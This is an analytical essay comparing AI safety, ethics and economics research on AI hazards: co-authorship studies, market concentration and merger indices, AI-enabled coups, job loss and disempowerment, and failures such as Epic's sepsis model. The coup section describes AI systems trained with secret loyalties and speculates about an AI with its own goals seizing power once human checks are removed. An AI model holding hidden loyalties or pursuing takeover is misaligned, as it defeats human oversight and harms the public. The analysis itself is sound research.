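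In this network, 83.1% of collaborations stayed inside one community. Roytburg and Miller also report figures of 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The three percentages are consistent with a network where, of every 1,000 links, about 469 join two safety authors, 362 join two ethics authors and 169 join one of each. If the same people had chosen partners at random, only about half of the links would have stayed inside one community, so chance does not explain this large separation.

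It is less clear whom the 83.1% figure describes. By the keyword method, 51% of the authors in the network are mixed, but the three percentages leave no room for a mixed group. Roytburg and Miller apparently either left these authors' links out of the calculation or assigned each author to a side. If they left them out, the figure describes only the other 49%. But the method could easily label an author mixed. "AI transparency" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, so one paper on explaining models could match both even if its author had no interest in the other field.

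### Removing the best-connected authors

Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chain of co-authors from each safety researcher to each ethics researcher, where such a chain existed. The 5% of authors with the most collaborators, around 230 people, were on 88.1% of these chains, and the top 1% were on 58.0%. This is the most quoted finding, though their abstract describes it in terms of papers rather than authors, with about 5% of papers carrying more than 85% of the connections between the fields.

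Nearly all of this concentration comes from the shape of the network, in which some people have far more co-authors than others, rather than from a few people working to connect the two fields. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random among the authors, the top 5% still lay on 86.4% of the chains. The difference from the 88.1% found with the real labels is statistically significant but tiny.

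They then removed the best-connected authors in stages. After the first 100 were removed, the share of chains running through the top 1% fell from 58.0% to zero, which they take as a sign of extreme fragility. But the top 1% is only about 46 people, so all of them had probably been removed by then, and the share fell to zero in the shuffled networks too. The share for the top 5% fell to 81.8% after 100 removals and 50.8% after 200, again close to the shuffled results. These are also shares of the chains that remain, so a drop means that more of those chains run through other people. It doesn't show how many chains have disappeared.

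The change in direct collaboration is a better sign of fragility. When Roytburg and Miller removed 400 prolific authors, about 9% of the network, links between communities fell from 16.9% to 9.3% of all links. Prolific authors therefore account for a disproportionate share of the contact between the fields.

The distances between researchers are also smaller than talk of a schism suggests. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other, compared with 21.5% when the field labels were shuffled. Only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers could do so, because ethics researchers are thinly connected even among themselves. By this measure, ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another.

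### Which safety researchers?

Silva and Oduro checked Roytburg and Miller's labels against their own. They agreed on 81.1% of the ethics papers they could match but on only 27.3% of the safety papers. Silva and Oduro define safety narrowly, as research on highly capable systems and on dangers such as misuse and loss of control, and would classify most of the other safety papers as reliability or general machine learning. Robustness has long been on the safety agenda, so neither definition is wrong. But much of the separation Roytburg and Miller measured may be between ethics researchers and people who make image classifiers more robust, rather than people who fear losing control of AI.

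Separate conferences explain only part of the divide between AI safety and ethics researchers. Silva and Oduro found that 97.1% of safety papers and 65.8% of ethics papers appear at the large machine-learning and language conferences. The abstracts differ more than the venues, with 78% of ethics abstracts mentioning harm to people or social groups, compared with 11% of safety abstracts.

### Shared problems and feared hazards

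The hazards that topped the Delphi study are not among the problems that the two literatures share. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assigned only 21 papers to AI-assisted design of biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, 40 to new forms of cyberattack, 20 to political destabilisation and coups, and 15 to job losses and wage polarisation. Silva and Oduro likewise found just 28 papers, 1.3% of their safety total, on biological risk, dangerous capabilities, deception and the control of untrustworthy models. Some of that work appears outside conferences, some may be too sensitive to publish, and topics such as coups are much harder to write papers about than flawed benchmarks.

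Publications show that ethics and safety researchers share a set of obstacles to dealing with almost any AI hazard: models that nobody can explain, unreliable tests, undocumented data and weak oversight. These obstacles give both groups practical reasons to cooperate, but they are not evidence that the groups fear the same events.

Neither publication study compares all four fields. Both leave out economics as a discipline, so their few papers on job losses come from ethics and safety researchers. The security research they include is mainly about attacks on AI models. Roytburg and Miller set their filter to reject papers on traditional cybersecurity, and the one security conference they included supplied 112 of their 6,442 papers.

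## Concentration of power

Economists, ethics researchers and safety researchers have all written at length about power concentration, in which economic, political or military power gathers in a few hands through AI. The Delphi study by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) placed it among the five most severe risks. But the fields worry about different actors. Economists mostly worry about a company without serious competitors, and ethics researchers about large technology companies that no public body can hold to account. Some safety researchers fear that a handful of people could take over a country.

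### The cost of models and data

The economic argument starts with costs. Korinek and Vipra (2024) explain in *Concentrating Intelligence* that a leading AI model is very expensive to train but cheap to run, so a company with many customers has a lower training cost per customer than a small rival. When they wrote, spending on computing power for the most advanced systems had roughly tripled every year for 15 years. Training Google's Gemini Ultra took about $130 million worth of computing in 2023, and three more years at that rate would raise the cost for a leading model to nearly $4 billion.

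Suppose AI companies together earn $12 billion a year before training costs, and each must spend $3 billion a year on training to stay at the frontier. The market can then support four companies. If training costs triple and earnings double, it can support only two, but if earnings quadruple instead, it can support five. The argument for an eventual monopoly depends on whether costs or earnings grow faster, which Korinek and Vipra don't know.

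Data may also favour large companies. Google can train on YouTube and xAI on posts from X, whereas 79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software. Developers can partly offset a shortage of text by having models generate more, but this takes computing power, so it may just shift the advantage to whoever owns the most chips. Forcing companies to share data would help newcomers but clash with privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, so an ethics researcher might share the economists' worry and still oppose their remedy.

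So far the market has not developed as the cost argument predicts. Korinek and Vipra's first draft, in September 2023, described a market that OpenAI dominated with GPT-4. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had surpassed the original GPT-4, and users comparing answers preferred the top-ranked model to the runner-up only about 55% of the time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are still close rivals at the end of 2026.

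The current competition among AI companies may not last. Korinek and Vipra note that digital platforms also went through years of loss-making competition before a few winners emerged. Those winners benefited because each new user made the platform more useful to others, whereas a ChatGPT user gains little when other people join. But AI companies may have an advantage that the platforms lacked, because a laboratory with better models can use them to build the next generation faster. If progress doesn't become much harder along the way, its lead will grow.

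### Control of chips, clouds and models

Ethics and political-economy researchers pay more attention to the companies that AI developers depend on. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, describes AI in *Artificial Power* (2025) as "fundamentally about concentration of power in the hands of Big Tech". It examines this power in workplaces, social services and government, where it finds that AI often increases inequality. It also argues that talk of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any mental task a person can) distracts from these harms.

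The economic case depends more on how good AI becomes. Korinek and Vipra cite economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that generative AI would add only 0.07% a year to growth over a decade. If so, they think market concentration would matter little in economic history. The AI Now Institute argues that even a mediocre system can give its owner power over a benefit claimant who cannot refuse it.

Much of the evidence on dependence comes from Korinek and Vipra's account. In early 2024, analysts estimated that Nvidia controlled 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips. Microsoft had invested nearly $14 billion in OpenAI and was its exclusive cloud provider, which Korinek and Vipra thought would let Microsoft "strangle" OpenAI if the two became competitors. Google and Amazon had invested in Anthropic. Microsoft also hired most of the staff of a smaller developer, Inflection AI, in exchange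 for a $650 million licensing deal. Antitrust authorities suspected that this was a disguised takeover.

Some of these ties have loosened, and OpenAI now buys computing from several providers. New companies can also enter the market, and xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. But xAI's founder, Elon Musk, was already a billionaire, so its success would do little to reassure the AI Now Institute.

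### Surveillance

Ethics researchers have long warned about facial recognition and other surveillance, but some of the best evidence on the political effects of surveillance comes from economists. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) found that local unrest in China led to more government purchases of facial-recognition AI, and that these purchases reduced later protests. The study covers one country and one technology, and it shows a government keeping power it already had.

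AI could also make surveillance much cheaper. In 1989 the East German secret police employed about 91,000 people to watch a country of 16 million, and also relied on a large network of informers. Most of that work was listening, reading and filing, which software can increasingly do. A government that needs fewer people for surveillance also has fewer who might leak its secrets or choose not to report what they see.

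### Replacing people who can refuse

Safety researchers have developed this last point furthest. In a 2025 interview on AXRP, a podcast on AI risk (episode 46), Tom Davidson of the Forethought Institute began by explaining how coups work without AI. Plotters need soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and either group may refuse. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to remove the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

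Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, describe three ways in which AI could remove this obstacle:

- A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader.
- Someone involved in training a system could give it a secret loyalty, which would take effect after the army or government had come to depend on it.
- A few people in a company or government could have sole access to AI that is exceptionally good at strategy, persuasion or hacking, and use it before anyone else catches up.

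Someone plotting to seize power with AI could be a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company. A perfectly obedient AI system would serve them very well, so the danger doesn't depend on a malfunction. This complicates alignment research, because researchers have to specify whose intentions an AI system should follow.

The evidence is much weaker than for the commercial routes, because nobody has carried out such a coup. The case rests on the history of ordinary coups and a forecast of what AI will be able to do. An army with AI commanders would still need people for repairs and supplies until machines could do that work, and rival agencies would probably have AI too. Developers could also train military systems to refuse illegal orders and test them for hidden loyalties. These obstacles make an early coup less likely, but most of them are safeguards that somebody would have to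 build and maintain.

A human coup might also help an AI system take power. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that plotters would have to trust their AI, because they could not easily use other people to control it at the same time. If the system had its own goals, the plotters would have removed the people best placed to stop it. The commenter conceded that if the AI handed power back to the plotters, this would be a sign, though not a very comforting one, that alignment was working.

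### What a market-concentration index can show

Competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of all companies' market shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. Four companies with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10% give

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

This is a high score by American standards. Under guidelines from 2023, the authorities presume that a merger between competitors is illegal if it takes the index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100. The previous thresholds were 2,500 and 200, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). The authorities also presume a merger is illegal if the merged company would have more than 30% of the market and the index rises by at least 100, according to the law firm O'Melveny's *US Antitrust Agencies Issue Final Merger Guidelines, Signal Continued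 Robust Enforcement*. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, confirmed in February 2025 that the guidelines remained in effect. Reason's *Meet the New FTC—Same as the Old FTC* criticised the decision, calling the focus on market shares outdated.

The European Commission adopted new guidelines in December 2026 for mergers notified from January 2027 (*New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats*, The Brussels Times, 2026). The April draft set out several "safe harbours", listed in Mondaq's *A New Playbook for M&A in the EU*. A merger would qualify if the companies' combined market share was below 25%, or if it was below 50% and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, rose by less than 150. It would also qualify if the HHI ended below 1,000, or between 1,000 and 2,000 after rising by less than 250. These thresholds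 were only indicative, and the Commission could still find harm on other grounds.

A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two companies' market shares. The table shows how the rules apply to two deals in the example market. For the second deal, the smallest company has 9% and a startup has the remaining 1%.

| Deal | Rise in HHI | HHI afterwards | American guidelines | EU draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
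| The companies with 20% and 10% merge | 400 | 3,400 | Presumed illegal | Outside the safe harbours |
| The company with 40% buys the startup | 80 | 3,062 | No presumption | Inside a safe harbour |

The index works well for assessing the merger of two established companies, but poorly for assessing the purchase of a promising startup before it has many customers. The Commission's new guidelines address this with advice on "killer acquisitions", in which the buyer may want to shut down a product that a rival is still developing. The thresholds concern only mergers, so they do not apply to a company that reaches 90% of the market by building better models.

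The result also depends on which companies count as separate. At the end of 2023, according to figures that Korinek and Vipra reproduce, OpenAI had 39% of spending on generative AI models, Microsoft 30% and Google 7%. Those three shares alone give an index of 2,470. But Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models, and counting the two as one company raises the index to 4,810. They had not merged, so the difference comes entirely from how one interprets Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and the cloud contract between them.

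Market shares also leave out models that nobody pays for. Meta's freely downloadable Llama models earned no revenue, so leaving them out made the market look more concentrated than it was. Market shares also leave out a company's strongest model if the company keeps it for its own researchers, even though Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear this kind of exclusive access.

The index does not measure a seizure of state power. Suppose four equally large companies supply a government with AI, which gives an index of 2,500. If the president uses systems from all four to replace disobedient officers and civil servants, the index stays at 2,500. Splitting one supplier in half would lower it to about 2,190 but leave the president just as powerful. Antitrust law can prevent a company from becoming the only seller, but a coup may involve a single buyer, in this case the government.

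### Spreading power or restricting capabilities

The fields' agreement does not extend to how many people should have powerful AI. Antitrust enforcement would keep several companies in the market, and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, would spread the technology much further. Licensing would limit who may build or release the most capable systems, and a central project run or backed by government would leave even fewer people in control of them. Korinek and Vipra generally favour competition but concede that it may "squarely collide" with efforts to regulate safety.

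The best argument for spreading power is that concentrated power is hard to take back. Someone planning a coup benefits from having AI that nobody else has, and a central project would give the strongest systems to the institution that already commands the army. Competitors with similar systems could notice an attempt and resist it. If a company lets people download its model, it can't cut them off later, and outsiders can examine the model, although finding a secret loyalty that way would be difficult. Licensing tends to protect incumbents, because large companies can more easily afford the paperwork. Korinek and Vipra raise this concern about the EU's AI Act, whose documentation requirements may burden small developers most.

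The market in 2026 gives this side some support. No laboratory has pulled far ahead of the others, and the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are only months behind the leading closed ones. However, anyone who downloads a model still needs computing power to run it. A small firm might run a few copies while a cloud company runs a million, so open models spread access more evenly than power.

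People who would restrict capabilities see the same short gap between closed and open models as a warning. If open models are only months behind, a dangerous ability that appears in a closed model may soon be available to everyone, whatever safeguards its developer applied. Nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. Suppose a model would let any single holder cause a mass-casualty attack, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so. The chance of an attack would be 0.0004% with four independent holders, but 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%, with a million. Competition adds to the danger when companies neglect safety research to release sooner.

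This calculation leaves out defence, since widely available AI also helps people find security flaws and design vaccines. For most abilities, the benefits of wide access probably outweigh the harm, so a general case against open models is unconvincing. But the argument for restricting access is hard to answer for a few abilities, such as designing a pathogen, where a single attacker can do enormous damage and a defence may take years. The disagreement is therefore partly about which abilities belong in that group, and partly about whether a state able to control them can be trusted with them.

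Some measures would restrict who holds a model while also preventing its owner from choosing who benefits. Korinek and Vipra suggest borrowing from the regulation of electricity companies, which must serve similar customers on similar terms. A similar rule for AI could prevent favours like the early access to GPT-4 that OpenAI gave a few companies, including Morgan Stanley and Duolingo. A licensed developer could keep its model's parameters secret while selling access to any customer and letting outside auditors check the model for hidden loyalties. Economists, ethics researchers and safety researchers could all support these measures. But utility regulation relies on a government that is stronger than the company and obeys the law, and in several of the coup scenarios the head of government plots the coup.

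## Loss of work and economic leverage

People can lose power without anyone plotting to take it if companies and governments stop needing their work. Economists have long studied how machines replace workers. Some AI safety researchers now worry more that people might then lose economic leverage, the bargaining power they have because firms and states need their work, taxes and cooperation. There is plenty of evidence on jobs, much of it conflicting, while the argument about leverage still rests on history and theory.

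### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists usually analyse automation with a task model, which Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo did much to develop. The model treats a job as a bundle of tasks. A new technology takes over some of them, makes others more valuable and creates a few new ones.

Suppose an accountant spends half her week preparing accounts and half advising clients, and AI learns to prepare the accounts for almost nothing. She can now serve twice as many clients, and advice becomes the valuable part of her job because it is the only thing limiting how many clients she can take. If competition then halves the price, the number of accountants depends on how much more clients buy. If they buy twice as much, employment stays the same. If they buy only 50% more, a quarter of the accountants lose their jobs, and if they buy three times as much, the profession grows by half. So even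 if we knew exactly what AI can do, that wouldn't be enough to predict how many jobs it will destroy.

Some workers who use AI chatbots are already taking on new tasks. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including software development, teaching and accountancy. In late 2024, about 17% of chatbot users whose employers promoted AI had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking the AI's output, compared with about 8% of those whose employers did not.

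New kinds of work have kept people employed through earlier waves of automation. A loom could only weave, so a weaver's children could move into work that machines couldn't do. But a sufficiently general AI system might learn new tasks about as fast as people invent them.

### How AI can cap a wage

A firm has no reason to pay a person more for a task than it would pay for AI to do it equally well. If a worker completes q units an hour and AI costs c per unit, the most the firm will pay per hour is

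w = q × c.

If AI translates just as well as a human translator for a tenth of a cent per word, a translator who manages 500 words an hour can't earn more than 50 cents an hour for translating. If somebody has to check the AI's work, at two cents per word, the limit rises to $10.50.

The cap holds only if customers are equally happy with the AI's work and the law allows it. AI suppliers must also compete, because a monopolist could charge nearly as much as the translator does. Finally, there must be enough computing power that everyone who wants it can buy it at close to its running cost.

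The cap applies to the task, so the translator can avoid it by changing jobs. If she can earn $25 an hour teaching, she can fall back on that until AI can teach as well.

Average wages might give little warning of a loss of economic leverage. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presents a simple model in which wages first rise as automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete. They rise because cheap machine output makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, and collapse when too many people compete for too few tasks. This result follows from the model's assumptions, chiefly that the share of tasks AI cannot do shrinks to zero by a fixed date.

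### Employment evidence up to late 2026

The best-known payroll study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), found a growing problem for young people but no general loss of jobs. It used records from ADP, an American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. Occupations were sorted into five groups by how much of the work a language model could speed up or take over. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

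Firms mostly reduced young people's employment by hiring fewer of them, since dismissals and departures did not rise. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, judging by how people use Anthropic's Claude. This fits the task model well, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Young workers' employment fell by 18 percentage points in the most exposed group relative to the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees shrinks the difference to 9 points and makes it only marginally significant. Education could be a rival explanation, or AI could be reducing employment more in occupations with many graduates, because language models are good at what people learn from books.

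Interest rates are the other possible cause. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*, one study found that job advertisements in exposed occupations began to decline in 2022, when rates were rising and ChatGPT had not yet been released. But the gap in the payroll data was still widening in mid-2026, long after rates had peaked, so rates are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

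The Danish study is harder to reconcile with an explanation based on AI. Humlum and Vestergaard linked their survey to official records and compared people who used chatbots with similar people who didn't. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they could rule out average effects larger than 2% on earnings or hours. Young people's employment in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but it fell no more in workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than in others. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues likewise found in *Generative AI* (October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations, while total employment at firms using AI intensively was much the same as at other firms.

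I don't think these results completely rule out AI as a cause. A firm that hasn't adopted it may still stop hiring juniors because it expects to adopt it soon, or because its customers now do the work themselves with a chatbot. Comparing adopters with non-adopters would miss both effects. The Danish data also end in December 2024 and concern chatbots, which are much less capable than the AI agents of 2026.

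The junior share of a company's staff can fall even when the number of junior jobs doesn't. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) uses 154 million employment records and 1.25 billion job advertisements from 41 countries. When a company adopted AI, the junior share of staff at its foreign affiliates fell relative to comparable firms, mainly because the affiliates employed more people in senior roles.

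Two studies of American graduates, both from September 2026, report different results that could both be right. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026, whether compared with previous summers, with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Counting those who wanted a job but weren't looking for one didn't change the result. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% among the graduates most exposed to AI. An average over all graduates can hide worse employment in a few subjects, and unemployment figures don't count a programmer who takes a job in a shop. The Census paper attributes part of the fall in earnings to moves into lower-paying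 sectors.

Unemployment claims show a similar pattern. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), in *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, found no statewide surge in claims from occupations exposed to AI up to May 2026, but claims did rise among exposed workers with college degrees and in the San Francisco Bay Area. Graduates who never found a first job generally can't claim, so the figures leave out the group people worry about most. In its October update, Yale's Budget Lab found no link between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*.

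AI has not caused mass unemployment. It has probably made it harder for some young people to start a career, although better data might reverse that conclusion. A shortage of first jobs can do lasting harm even if total employment does not fall, because today's junior workers would normally become the senior staff of the 2040s.

### From lost jobs to lost leverage

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AI eventually does most paid work better and more cheaply than people can, people will lose much more than their wages. Voting and consumer choice give people some control over institutions, but institutions also depend on people. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so rulers damage the state if they ruin its population. Companies need staff and customers with money to spend. Kulveit and colleagues think that this dependence may protect people more than elections do, and that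 it helped bring about public schooling and wider political rights.

Their main historical evidence is the rentier state, a country that lives on income from oil or similar sources. Its government can keep the army and the elite loyal without collecting much tax from everyone else, and tends to listen to its citizens less. Drago and Laine (2025) build their argument in *The Intelligence Curse* on the same comparison. The title alludes to the "resource curse", the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to be badly governed. In an earlier version, Drago likened artificial general intelligence to coal and oil because only very wealthy organisations could develop it and a few would control it.

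The two works differ on who ends up with power. Drago and Laine mainly fear states and companies that no longer have a reason to care about ordinary people. Kulveit and colleagues also consider a world in which AI systems make most decisions and nobody is really in charge, even though each system does what its operator asked. Competition could produce either outcome without a coup, because a company that keeps its human staff loses business to one that replaces them with AI, and governments face similar pressure from rival states.

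A tax example shows how economic leverage could shift from workers to owners of capital. American workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. Suppose output is 100 and the government's only tax takes 30% of wages, which raises 18. If labour's share falls to 20%, the same tax raises 6, and the government must raise the other 12 elsewhere, for example with a 15% tax on capital income.

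| | Labour gets 60% | Labour gets 20% | Labour gets 20%, with a capital tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| Wage tax (30%) | 18 | 6 | 6 |
| Capital tax (15%) | – | – | 12 |
| Total revenue | 18 | 6 | 18 |

The budget is fully funded again, but workers now supply a third of the revenue instead of all of it. If they stopped work in protest, the government could still collect the other two-thirds as long as the machines kept running, so it would have more to fear from the machines' owners than from the workers.

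Economic growth doesn't restore this leverage. If output triples while labour's share falls to 20%, total wages are still 60, and the wage tax brings in 18. Nobody need be poorer, but workers' wages would buy only a fifth of what the economy makes, so workers would have less influence over what it makes. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In their worse case, absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities, which could end in human extinction. That outcome depends on several more assumptions than a shortage of jobs for young programmers does.

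### Objections to the argument

Economists usually answer the fear that machines will do everything with the principle of comparative advantage. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because typing would take time away from her work in court. Similarly, people could keep working even if AI were better at every task, as long as AI had more valuable uses.

Comparative advantage can protect wages only while computing power is scarce. Suppose an hour on a chip can produce $100 worth of research or ten routine reports. Using the chip for reports costs $10 of lost research per report, so someone who writes one report an hour can earn up to $10 an hour. If companies build so many chips that the price of an hour falls to the cost of running the chip, say $1, the limit falls to 10 cents. Comparative advantage guarantees that there is something useful for people to do, but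 not that it pays enough to live on. Shortages of chips or electricity could protect wages for years, though much of the gain would go to chip owners.

Adoption may also be slow. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. That period isn't over, but Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has acknowledged that AI has so far displaced fewer workers than he had expected, according to Fairlie and Wu. In Denmark, most employers in the exposed occupations had adopted chatbots and reorganised work around them without any visible change in pay or hours. Slow adoption gives governments time to respond, but it doesn't refute a theory of *gradual* disempowerment, and a slow change may cause less alarm than a sudden one.

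*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This is a fair point about any forecast that spans decades, although progress has shown little sign of interruption since 2025.

The objection I find most persuasive is that political rights don't rest only on labour. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and oil didn't make its government indifferent to Norwegians. A defender of the theory could reply that pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and that Norway still needs its people's work and taxes. No modern state has been able to dispense with nearly all its citizens' labour, so no past case can settle the matter. Experience in oil states suggests that weak institutions are in danger when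 a government depends less on its citizens, but that strong ones may survive at least a partial loss of that dependence, as Norway's did.

An economist can take AI's political danger seriously without accepting the extinction scenario. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) argues that fears of malicious superintelligence and killer robots have overshadowed AI's political and economic risks, but accepts that AI might create abundance and unprecedented freedom. Saeri and colleagues also draw on the idea that power depends on the need for human labour when they discuss why the experts in their Delphi study expected some risks to persist despite mitigations.

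### Remedies and who supports them

Labour law is the most familiar remedy, and the one closest to AI ethics, where researchers have long written about workplace surveillance and exploitative conditions. Notice periods and a right to be consulted would help people who already have jobs, but would do little for the young people in the payroll studies, whom firms never hired. Strict rules on dismissal might make firms even more reluctant to hire them. Requiring humans in certain roles, such as judge, would preserve jobs and the ability to refuse an order, but would make services more expensive.

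Taxes on capital would cover the budget shortfall. Economists have studied these taxes most closely and disagree about them, since they can discourage investment and companies can shift profits abroad. Some safety researchers favour them, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest progressive taxes on AI revenue to support people and subsidise human participation in important sectors. But they also warn that redistribution would make people who once supported the state with their taxes depend on it for their income, which would give the state leverage over them.

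Shared ownership might avoid some of this. In the example above, a fund that owned a quarter of all capital would receive 20% of output before tax, as much as all wages combined. The benefit would depend on who controls the fund. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth since 1982, but in 2016 the governor cut it roughly in half to help close a budget deficit. Shares in people's own names would be harder to take away, though some people would sell them. Even secure owners can lose influence, as English landowners did when industrialists overtook them (an example Kulveit and colleagues take from another writer). Shared ownership appeals to economists who dislike high taxes and to safety researchers who want people to keep some power of their own, but I know of no survey of how many in either field support it.

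Safety campaigners are the strongest supporters of slower deployment, and the 2023 pause letter listed lost jobs among its reasons. Slower deployment would give workers time to retrain and governments time to change their taxes. It would also delay any benefits of the technology, and a country that slowed down alone might lose ground to one that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps unless many countries adopt them.

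Economists and safety researchers come closest to agreeing on the direction the technology should take. *The Intelligence Curse* calls for technology that keeps people economically relevant, along with stronger democratic institutions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found flat or rising employment where people used AI mainly to complement their own work, although newer usage data were more mixed. This direction is hard to maintain because companies choose between helping staff and replacing them based on profit, and a tool that helps an accountant this year may do her job next year.

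## Unreliable AI in critical systems

Companies and public bodies sometimes hand work to AI before it can do the work well. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar et al., 2022) describes how Michigan's MIDAS algorithm falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment benefit fraud. One of those people, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. Many such failures are already on record, so researchers can study this hazard without forecasting.

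### A sepsis model that missed most cases

In sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. A 2021 study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals.

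Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67%). It still raised alerts for 6,971 patients, of whom only 843 had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not promptly treated with antibiotics.

The study measured accuracy by the "area under the curve", the chance that the model gives a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

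In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of those researchers, blamed the model's training labels. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It had dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, so the model learned to predict what clinicians had already noticed. The model also used antibiotics as an input. Such a model can score well in a test without giving doctors new information.

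Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92, and the new model outperformed the old one in all four systems. But with the alert threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

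Most of those false alarms occur because sepsis is rare. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, where the model scored 0.92, about 180 of every 10,000 visits in the analysis involved sepsis. The model caught 60% of them, giving 108 correct alerts. It also flagged 4% of the other 9,820 visits, giving about 393 false alerts, so nearly four alerts in five were wrong. Even so, the model is a clear improvement on the old version, which more than 100 organisations were still using in August 2025.

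### How tested systems fail in use

Unfamiliar data, like bad labels, can make a test misleading. Across hospitals, the first Epic model's area under the curve ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The second version also differed between sites, although each site had tuned it on local records. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed to set the threshold at 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. Michigan would have missed more cases if it had used Emory's threshold, even with no fault in the software.

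Sometimes the test itself contains mistakes. The benchmark τ-bench uses simulated customer service to test AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves using software tools. Its original 50 airline tasks included 24 with errors such as wrong answer keys or ambiguous instructions, so an agent could lose marks for handling a task correctly.

Human supervision often fails as well. Idaho limited support for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities using a formula whose developers had to discard two-thirds of their records as faulty. According to Raji and colleagues, even the officials who reviewed appeals felt they lacked the authority and expertise to question the result. Hospital staff can make the opposite mistake, ignoring correct alarms after constant false ones.

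Errors also spread between connected systems. The tenant-screening company RealPage attached a false arrest record to Davone Jackson, who lost a place in low-income housing and moved into a motel room with his nine-year-old daughter. An estimated nine in ten American landlords use such screening reports, so one false record can affect a tenant's applications to many landlords.

### Small errors in long tasks

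An agent may need dozens or hundreds of steps to finish a task. If it has a 99% chance of getting each step right, and the steps are independent, its chance of getting all of them right is

- 0.99^20 ≈ 82% over 20 steps
- 0.99^100 ≈ 37% over 100 steps.

To finish 100 steps nine times out of ten, it would need about 99.9% at each step.

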